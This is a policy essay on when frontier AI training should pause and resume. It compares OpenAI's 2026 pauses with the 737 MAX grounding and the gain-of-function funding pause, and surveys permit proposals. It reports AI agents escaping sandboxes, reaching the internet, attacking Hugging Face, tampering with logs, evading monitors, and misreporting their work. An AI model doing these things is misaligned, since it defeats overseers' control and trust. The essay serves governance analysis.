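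| Boeing 737 MAX flights, 2019–2020 | Two crashes that killed 346 people | New software, rewiring, pilot training | The FAA | 20 months |
| Funding for some virus research, 2014–2017 | Laboratory accidents; disputed flu experiments | A new policy for reviewing each project | The US government | 38 months |

### OpenAI's August restart

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyberattack ability in Astra. Its Preparedness Framework then required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had therefore published this requirement well before the pause, but it was still working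 out which safeguards it needed while the work was stopped, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out most of what the company decided. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It reviewed research jobs one by one and let each resume when it met the new requirements:

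- **Isolation:** Jobs that run code written by a model need a stronger sandbox. Breaking into one job or supporting service must not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.
- **Monitoring:** Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the job.
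- **Alignment:** OpenAI requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

An outsider with access could check the first two, but OpenAI gives no measure of how strong the evidence of alignment must be.

Meeting these requirements took substantial computing power and engineering time, which suggests OpenAI wanted more than good publicity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Brockman said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

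OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August but held back some smaller experimental runs. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The evidence that Astra was dangerous had therefore become stronger during the slowdown, but OpenAI's assessment of its safeguards and of the model's behaviour had become more favourable. No outside body had to agree with that assessment.

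### The September pause

The new requirements failed in an important respect on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted. An agent that OpenAI was training on an offline search task got past its network restrictions and asked a public chatbot for help. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

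The assumption about monitoring held. The system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports. But an automatic cut-off failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit. If the alert fell under August's 30-minute rule, they missed the deadline by two hours.

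OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running. This time the company announced, along with the pause, that before resuming it would have to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

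These conditions were clearer than August's, since a tester can check whether a particular gap is closed. The red-teaming condition was weaker because OpenAI could meet it by running the tests, whatever the results. The company also didn't announce how long the pause would last or exactly which models it covered, according to Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026).

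Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The tests were a serious effort, and OpenAI fixed the problems they exposed, but its statement doesn't rule out a harder route, such as one that would take a capable agent a week of work.

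The 11 days seem to run from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. It announced the wider pause on 25 September, six days before the restart. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the public had no chance to object beforehand. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, which they found in a separate pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

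During the pause, Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, had asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or just patch the problem and resume as soon as it could (Exame). The two published conditions concerned the defences around the model, and a company could meet them without learning why its agents kept looking for ways to escape. OpenAI did go further than those conditions. Training in the run that caused the trouble had already penalised such escapes, and OpenAI would not restart that run but planned a new one with more alignment measures, according to Qianlong. This suggests that OpenAI also saw a problem in the model that better network controls wouldn't fix.

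On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). Neither The Straits Times nor The Tribune mentions such a document in its account of the restart three days later.

In their essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman say the pause put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and that the company paused without knowing whether others had comparable standards, InfoCom reports. They want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set threshold. But they don't explain what evidence satisfied OpenAI in September, which would have been a useful example of how their proposal might work.

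### Delays without a test for resuming

Anthropic initially argued, in August, that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if people followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its models had also broken into real organisations during tests, so Anthropic and OpenAI had drawn different conclusions from similar incidents. Both were preparing to go public, which gave them a financial reason to avoid a long delay.

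After reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, Anthropic froze some of the environments in which it trains frontier models, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, according to Qianlong. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic gave the length of the pause in its higher-risk environments as several weeks. Like OpenAI, it decided for itself what to stop and for how long.

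Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for new frontier models by six weeks, until January 2027. According to InfoCom, the company told TechCrunch that safety incidents had not prompted the decision. Like Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, this delay ends on a set date, regardless of what anyone has learned by then. The extra weeks could still be useful if staff used them for work that changed how the company trained the next model.

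Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, objects that Amodei hasn't explained how he would recognise that Anthropic should stop altogether. Without that explanation, it is also hard to tell what would persuade the company to start again.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Mowshowitz, who quotes the interview, thought these were compelling reasons not to release it. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business.

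The reasons amount to a modest rule that a new model shouldn't behave worse than the previous one. It prevents a decline but doesn't establish that the previous model was safe enough. A company could also keep passing while its models grew more capable and their behaviour stayed the same. The decision also stopped only a release. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model with more reinforcement learning and build future GPT-6 models from it. A regulator that counted this as a pause would have missed the continuing development.

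The US government singled out Claude Fable 5 for intervention, and Anthropic's customers lost access to the model for about 18 days. During that time, Mike Krieger, the head of Anthropic's Labs group, said publicly that he wasn't sure why the government had chosen it or what would happen to it, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. Others at Anthropic may have known more. But a developer that doesn't know the objection can't gather evidence to answer it, and outsiders can't judge whether the government was right to relent.

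### Coordinated pausing

Researchers had noticed the missing conditions three years earlier. In a survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that AI companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), cite this result and propose a procedure for doing it:

1. A developer or an outside organisation tests a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
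2. If the model fails, its developer pauses further training of that model and pauses work on similar ones. It also holds back deployment and related publications.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and puts safety measures in place, perhaps with outside help.
5. Developers resume once they reach "certain safety thresholds".

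Alaga and Schuett leave those thresholds to later research. They treat the thresholds for stopping and restarting as closely related, and suggest setting the restart threshold higher, so that a model has to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. This would prevent a developer from resuming after a small change that barely gets the model through the original test. They also expect the decision to require discretion, because it depends on social and organisational factors as well as technical ones.

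Comparing the two thresholds this way is less helpful for a capability red line, because a developer can train a model to behave better and retest it, but usually wants to keep the ability that made the model cross the line. Astra hadn't become worse at cyberattacks by the time OpenAI released it. Permission to resume therefore has to depend on something other than the measurement that triggered the stop, such as the safeguards or the model's propensity to misuse its abilities.

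The proposal has four versions, which differ mainly in who decides that the pause can end: each developer alone, the developers together, an auditor they all share, or a regulator. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions to the first, in which companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were closest to that first version, except that no other company had to stop.

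### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA had a much clearer problem to solve with the 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling, but it relied on one sensor at a time. In crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, a false reading made it push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after several other regulators had acted.

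The grounding order didn't contain a list of repairs, because investigators were still learning what had happened. In August 2020, however, the FAA published its proposed conditions and gave the public 45 days to comment. Its final airworthiness directive, which it issued on 18 November 2020 as it lifted the grounding, required airlines to do the following before an aircraft flew passengers again:

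- install new software that compares both sensors, acts only once each time the aircraft approaches a stall, and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull back;
- install new display software, so that a warning appears when the sensors disagree;
- change the wiring that controls the horizontal tail;
- adopt revised emergency procedures;
- test the sensors and make a test flight with each aircraft.

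The FAA required new training for pilots, including time in a simulator. It also insisted on inspecting each newly built MAX itself, a task it had previously delegated to Boeing.

The FAA also tested for faults other than the one that caused the crashes. In June 2019 its pilots simulated a failure in a flight-control computer and found that this could also push the nose down in a way that was hard to correct in time. Boeing had to redesign the software further, which added months to the grounding. The FAA and regulators from Canada, Europe and Brazil later had airline pilots with different levels of experience test the new procedures. This mattered because Boeing's original safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within seconds.

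Critics have attacked both the 737 MAX's original approval and its return to service. In September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed the crashes partly on the FAA's poor oversight of Boeing when it first certified the aircraft. That December, a Senate committee concluded that Boeing officials had improperly coached test pilots during simulator tests for the return to service. The FAA disputed the allegations and stood by its decision. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because the factory had left out the bolts that held it in place. The FAA's conditions had dealt with the flight controls and would not have prevented such a failure.

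### Research on more dangerous viruses

In 2011 two research teams announced they had altered the H5N1 flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. This is a form of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Supporters argued that the work could help scientists recognise a coming pandemic, but critics feared it could cause one. In the summer of 2014 American government laboratories had a series of accidents, including the possible exposure of dozens of staff to live anthrax. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for experiments reasonably expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or more transmissible between mammals through the air.

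The announcement required the government to adopt a new policy on such research before the pause could end. It didn't require anyone to show that the research was safe. Similarly, the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would end once a new department had written its rules.

The government commissioned a risk and benefit study of more than 1,000 pages from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The data on laboratory accidents were too poor to give reliable absolute probabilities, and much of the study therefore compared the risks of working with altered viruses with those of working with natural strains. An advisory board of scientists made recommendations in 2016. On 19 December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services published its framework for funding decisions, and the National Institutes of Health lifted the pause the same day.

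Under the framework, a panel in the department reviewed each proposal that a funding agency referred to it, using eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The virus is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The possible benefits to society justify the risks.
4. No safer method would answer the same question equally well.
5. The researchers and their institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
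6. They will communicate the results responsibly.
7. The funding allows continuing oversight.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

None of the criteria gives a maximum accident probability. The panel had to weigh each project as a whole, and Alaga and Schuett later expected the same for AI.

The main complaint was that outsiders couldn't see how the department approved experiments. In 2019 the public health researchers Tom Inglesby and Marc Lipsitch objected that it hadn't published its reasons or named the reviewers. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the framework covered research "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more dangerous virus but gave funding agencies no standard for deciding which proposals met that description. An agency could therefore keep a project away from the panel by reading the phrase narrowly.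 In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to replace the rules.

### What carries over to AI

An AI incident can involve both kinds of problem. The gap in OpenAI's network controls in September resembled the fault in MCAS, because engineers could identify it, close it and test the repair by attacking the system. Nobody has found a comparable fault that explains why agents keep trying to get out. On that problem, developers are closer to the virus researchers, who couldn't repair the danger because it came from the ability they were studying. A regulator that treats the whole incident as a network fault will let training resume once the network is secure, even though the model may still try to get out.

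Even a good repair gives less assurance for a model in training than for an aircraft, because the model keeps changing. The FAA approved one design and could check every 737 MAX against it. The January 2024 accident also shows that a regulator may overlook weaknesses elsewhere in a company if it examines only the fault that caused the last incident.

The FAA's tests of pilots are easier to copy. Boeing assumed pilots would react within seconds, and OpenAI expected its staff to resolve a serious alert within 30 minutes. A regulator could stage an escape without warning the staff on duty and time how long they took to stop it. Such a test doesn't require a theory of alignment, and with one, OpenAI might have discovered its faulty cut-off before 20 September.

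Two of the virus criteria also apply well to AI. The criterion about safer methods would require a developer to explain why it needs its most capable model for a project when an older one might be enough. Under the criterion about the institution, reviewers would examine the developer's record, such as whether it acted on earlier warnings. But the review will work only if it covers the right models. If a company decides for itself whether a new model is "significantly more capable", it has the same discretion that the auditors found the funding agencies had.

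The virus pause also shows that a regulator can make exceptions without lifting a ban. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten of them, including work on MERS. OpenAI similarly gave safety and alignment work priority in August when moving to its new, more secure environments. Such exceptions make a long pause easier to bear, but each one needs its own review, including the safety exemption from Anthropic's waiting period.

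The difference in length is harder to interpret. The FAA's grounding lasted about 56 times as long as OpenAI's 11-day pause in September. Some of that difference is reasonable, because OpenAI could patch its software in days and didn't have to retrain thousands of pilots or modify hundreds of aircraft. But the FAA also spent much of its time finding faults that nobody had been looking for and letting outsiders challenge the proposed repairs. OpenAI found some faults of this kind during its pause but left no time for outsiders to challenge its fixes.

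## Who should decide, and by what procedure?

Under the AI laws now in force in Europe and the United States, governments can do more about a model on sale than about one still in training. The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and call on a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

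The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble suggests that some purely internal use doesn't count as putting a model on the market. But a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10^25 calculations (FLOP). The Commission may therefore hear of a large training run before it starts, but the Act gives it no express power to forbid one.

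The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers training and internal use. A signatory must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, allow a safety margin, and keep developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks meet the criteria. But the company writes the criteria and decides whether it has met them. It doesn't need the Commission's agreement before going ahead, though the Commission can challenge the decision later.

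California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups an Illinois law, SB 315, with these two as transparency legislation. California and New York can seek fines from companies that break the rules, but neither requires companies to get permission for anything.

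The California and New York laws also include no mechanism for checking that a company follows its own framework, as Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, notes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. The published framework may not be the main one a company uses to make decisions, either. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one document for California's law and kept another for its real decisions. OpenAI (2026) described a similar arrangement when it published its Frontier Governance Framework, saying that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. This is harmless if the internal rules are stricter, but a state can enforce only what the law covers.

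Congress has not passed a comparable law. President Trump issued an executive order on AI in 2026, but Amodei thought it should have gone further and required testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei welcomed the accord, which is voluntary, but warned that one company breaking its commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

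| Rules | Can anyone outside the company refuse a training run? | Internal use? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No express power | Doubtful | Yes, by restriction or recall |
| EU Code of Practice | No, the company decides | No, the company decides | No, the company decides |
| California and New York laws | No | No | No |
| White House Accord | No | No | No |

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's principles

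In June 2026 Amodei proposed treating frontier models like aircraft. An outside body would test each model, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that didn't meet high safety standards. Anthropic (2026) published the details the same month in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it.

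Anthropic proposes several ways to stop a dangerous model. In one, a government agency could act if the developer hadn't published the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it had fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use, but none of these remedies would stop a training run.

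Amodei's five principles of November go further, since they would also let the government block training and internal use. They would require risk assessments, a waiting period between models, testing by government agencies or organisations those agencies license, and embedded evaluators. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile summary on a conservative blog, gives the most detail on how blocking would work. The government would have to follow a defined administrative process. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures required at each, and could block a model that passed a threshold without them. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

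The power to block a model for lacking safeguards matters because an agency would struggle to prove that a takeover was imminent. An industry draft bill in October would have let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm, and would have overridden some state laws. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI says this is the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted. He agrees with much of Amodei's essay but predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong legislation in practice. Amodei has promised to make passing his principles one of his top priorities. Congress could test that promise and Bullock's prediction by writing a bill based on those principles.

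Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed every rule (both quoted by Mowshowitz). Liability matters less for a takeover, because there might be no court left to hear a lawsuit.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator sees how a developer works from day to day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's September proposal that such evaluators check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". They would verify that the developer follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares this to bank supervision and would allow evaluators from the government or from private organisations it licenses.

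An embedded evaluator might have noticed in May that OpenAI's agents were learning to break out of their test environments, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. A tester given the finished model for three days probably wouldn't have. But noticing isn't enough, because OpenAI already had warnings that it missed or didn't act on, and the role Amodei described in September would let evaluators report problems but not stop a run.

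Access has also been less complete than promised. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but says companies aren't giving evaluators as much access as employees have, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect. A law could partly solve this problem by making evaluators responsible for keeping secrets and letting the regulator decide what a company may withhold. Banks, for example, can't use commercial sensitivity as a reason to withhold information about their loans from supervisors.

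### Approval before training

Two years before Amodei proposed blocking training runs, Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, described how pre-approval could develop out of existing rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) begins with a duty to notify the government of large runs. The government would later require a safety case before training, covering the abilities the developer expects, its security and its testing plans. Eventually a regulator would have to approve the run, as regulators already approve rocket launches and some biological experiments. The run wouldn't go ahead unless the regulator could be assured that the risk was low enough. Release would require a separate decision.

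Belfield proposes that large data centres send auditors regular usage reports, to catch companies that train without asking permission. In one version, an auditor would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor wouldn't learn what the chip was computing. Governments could also make a company's access to advanced chips depend on its compliance, which is a strong incentive because a frontier run is impossible without them.

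Belfield would apply the rules to training runs above a threshold of computing power, 10^26 FLOP when he wrote, and raise the threshold over time so that it covered only the largest models. This works for monitoring the leading companies but works badly for a capability red line, because software keeps getting more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain that Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in late 2024 would take about 10^25 by late 2026. The threshold would have to fall to keep covering models of that ability.

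### The AI Futures Project's plan

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wants the American government to begin with rules that are easy to enforce. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which its researchers wrote in about a week and call tentative, sets out four options:

1. A temporary pause on making frontier models more capable. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
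2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for research on capabilities.
3. An age limit on the models that companies use for AI research. They might have to have finished training at least nine months earlier, which is three times the longest initial wait that Amodei suggests.
4. A maximum level of risk, which outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate for each company over a specific future period.

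The government would start near the top of the list and move down as it became better prepared, choosing either the second or the third option, but not both.

The second option addresses a problem with Anthropic's safety exemption, which is that safety research can also make models more capable. Companies would publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would then pay for the work but share the benefit with its rivals, so the regulator wouldn't have to judge the purpose of every experiment. But safety researchers might avoid using a company's best code in case it leaked, which would make their work less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and adjust the rules before raising it.

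It accepts that fixed shares slow progress most at low levels of ability, when extra time is worth least. The age limit does better because it has more effect when progress is faster. It would also let the public use a model before its developer used it to build another. But auditors would have to decide which uses counted as AI research, a judgement the first option doesn't need.

The AI Futures Project considers the fourth option ideal, but it is also the hardest to carry out. As an example, the project suggests limiting each company to about a 1% risk of AI takeover per month. Three companies at that limit would together reach a 40% chance of a takeover in about 17 months (1 − 0.99^51). The project supposes that racing ahead at full speed would carry a 75% risk, and that 40% might be the best the United States could achieve on its own while staying ahead of China. These figures are only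 examples, but they show that a limit based on what is achievable can be far looser than the limits in other industries.

### What the rules for a permit have to settle

Two laws that both require approval before training could still differ greatly in how often regulators refuse it, depending largely on who has the burden of proof. Belfield's regulator refuses whenever it can't be assured that the risk is low. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers might limit an agency to acting on the listed violations, without relying on its own view of the risk. If the evidence were inconclusive, as it was after Apollo's three days with Astra, Belfield's regulator would refuse unless the developer had better evidence. Anthropic's agency couldn't refuse on the basis of uncertainty alone, though it might argue that three days was too little time, which is one of the listed violations.

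A law also has to say what happens if the regulator doesn't answer in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI must evaluate models before release but can't block them, and developers can release a model if CAISI misses its deadline. The requirement would then depend on CAISI's capacity. If an agency could finish 10 evaluations a year and companies submitted 20 models, half the models would be released without an evaluation. A company might even avoid evaluation by submitting a large, confusing file shortly before a busy period.

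Treating silence as refusal removes that incentive but lets officials stop a company by doing nothing. A compromise would be to keep the model on hold after the deadline, make the agency publicly explain the delay, and let the developer ask a court to order a decision. The court would set a date for the decision, but the agency would still make it.

A permit could last a few months and end early if the safety case behind it stopped applying. Anthropic's six-month reporting period seems too long for a permit, given that the company finished training three models between July and October 2026. When a permit ended, the developer would have to apply again to continue, whereas under an open-ended permit the regulator would have to find a reason to stop the developer.

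A regulator can apply the rules on revocation only to incidents it hears about, so it matters what companies must report and when. Anthropic's framework defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to subvert the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and although some agents tried to tamper with logs, a company's lawyers could argue that the agents were in a cyberattack test or that the risk of catastrophe hadn't materially increased. A regulator would do better to require reports of any escape from a sandbox and any attempt to alter monitoring, whether or not it causes harm.

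Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, as in California. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, so an agent could escape and the company could stop training, patch the gap and start again before the report was due. A permit could instead require notice within hours and be suspended automatically after certain events, such as an agent reaching the internet. The developer would then need the regulator's approval to resume.

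A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can look for one that asks few questions. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, rating them on the rigour of their public reasoning, and assigning highly rated ones to companies at random. Evaluators would also have to disclose their funding and any shares they held, and might have to wait before taking a job with a developer. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier companies, and thinks that government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing.

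Ball reports that financial auditors charge public companies, on average, less than 0.1% of the companies' revenue. At that rate, an AI company with revenue of $500 million would pay its auditor less than $500,000 a year, enough for perhaps two or three specialists. The largest companies, which are the ones with frontier models, could afford far more.

### One application, from notice to permit

The application below is an illustration assembled from published proposals. No regulator uses this procedure, and the developer, dates and quantities are invented. The developer wants to train a new model and then use it for internal research.

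| Stage | Document due | Who checks it | Ground for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, three months before training | Planned computing power, site and start date; which existing models helped to design the run | The agency, using reports from data centres (Belfield) | The figures don't match, or the developer hasn't corrected an earlier violation |
| Approval to train | Safety case, forecast of the model's abilities, security plan, results that would stop the run | The agency and two evaluators assigned at random (Anthropic) | The agency can't be assured that the risk is low |
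| Training | Test results at agreed stages; incident reports within hours | Embedded evaluators (Amodei) | The model exceeds the forecast, or an agent leaves its sandbox |
| After training | Risk assessment and the records behind it | The two evaluators, during the waiting period | Too little time or access; evidence that the model influenced; missing safeguards |
| Internal use | Request naming the tasks, permissions, number of copies and dates | The agency | The safety case doesn't cover the use requested |

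On 1 March the developer gives notice of the run and discloses that its current model wrote most of the training code. The agency asks the responsible employees to explain a random sample of that code without AI help. They can't explain one part of the scoring system, so the developer rewrites that part before submitting the safety case.

The developer forecasts that the new model will score six points higher than the current one on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 1 June the agency approves training up to a gain of eight points. By 10 July the partly trained model has gained nine, so the approval lapses. The developer stops the run and submits a revised case. Two weeks later the agency raises the ceiling to 12 points and requires stronger isolation for any job in which the model runs code. Training ends in mid-September with a gain of 11.

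Suppose a developer has asked to run 2,000 copies of a model on research for its successor. During a 60-day waiting period, the evaluators find no serious misbehaviour. But the model often mentions that it might be in a test, and they report that they can't tell how it would behave if it felt sure it wasn't. The agency refuses the request, because the developer has the burden of proof and the evidence is inconclusive.

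In mid-November the agency grants a smaller permit. For 90 days, the developer may run up to 200 copies of the model, on a network with no route to the internet, to find and fix bugs in its customer software. The copies can't read or change the code for training the next model, or write tests for it. Embedded evaluators can see the activity logs, which the model can't alter. If a copy gets past a network restriction, the permit is suspended until the developer can explain both why the copy tried and how it succeeded.

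The developer can come back with better evidence, such as test results showing that the model still behaves well when its awareness of being tested is suppressed. The bug-fixing work will also produce records of real use, and a serious violation in those records would be a good reason never to grant access to the training code.

Because of the procedure, the developer lost two weeks in July and 60 days in the autumn, plus any part of the three months' notice that it didn't need for its own preparations. It also lost the use it most wanted.

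### Do officials know enough?

Ball objects that officials couldn't write good standards. In February 2026 he argued that a group of bureaucrats would probably make safety and security worse, because nobody knew what the best safeguards were, and AI itself would soon change them. He thought trusting the companies was the best available option, provided someone checked them. He proposed private auditors under public oversight, like financial auditors.

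Amodei writes that Anthropic had a similar worry to Ball's and at first supported only transparency laws. Rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Amodei changed his mind because he thinks the risks have become clear. Ball wrote before agents attacked Hugging Face, an incident that makes it harder to defend leaving every safeguard to the companies.

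Private audits would improve on the present laws, but they wouldn't settle whether a model should continue past a red line. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with written accounting principles, while an auditor of an AI company could only check whether the company followed its own plan. A company with a weak plan could pass, so someone would still have to decide whether the plan is good enough.

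Requiring a safety case answers part of Ball's objection, because the developer has to design the safeguards instead of officials. But officials still have to recognise a bad argument, which takes much of the same knowledge as designing safeguards. Few governments seem ready for this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information. Most had institutions for governing AI, but fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for controlling how models are deployed. A regulator that can't judge a safety case could still use the AI Futures Project's simpler options, since checking how a company divides its computing power takes less expertise than predicting what a model will do.

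### Who would control the regulator?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and keep everyone else out.

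HotAir makes a more personal version of the second complaint, arguing that the outside auditors belong to the same small movement as Anthropic's founders and would let the company control its competitors. Much of the article is insinuation about people's private lives, but the field of AI evaluation is small, and a developer shouldn't be assessed by its friends. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would help, as would using evaluators from inside the government.

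A critic quoted by HotAir objects that Anthropic's 10^25 threshold is about 1% of the computing power that today's frontier models use, and would catch much smaller companies. But the June framework also requires a company to pass the test for revenue or research spending, which most start-ups wouldn't. The October draft is better evidence for the critics, because in it the industry did try to weaken the government's power to block models. Investors don't seem to have considered Amodei's plan much of a threat to Anthropic. The company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day he published it and announced the training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though a single day's trading can have many causes.

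Westover and Sheffield fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". A regulator could make that approval less useful to companies by publishing what each permit doesn't establish. In the illustration, the agency would have to state publicly that nobody knew how the model behaved when it detected no monitoring. Keeping companies liable would also stop them from using a permit as a defence in court.

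Even if companies don't capture the regulator, a hostile government could misuse its power over permits. Officials could refuse a permit to punish a company that had criticised the president, or approve a dangerous model because the army wanted it. But governments can interfere without a licensing law, as the American government did when it intervened against Claude Fable 5 and left even a senior Anthropic executive unsure of the reason. A law that requires officials to give reasons and lets companies appeal might therefore protect companies better than they are protected now.

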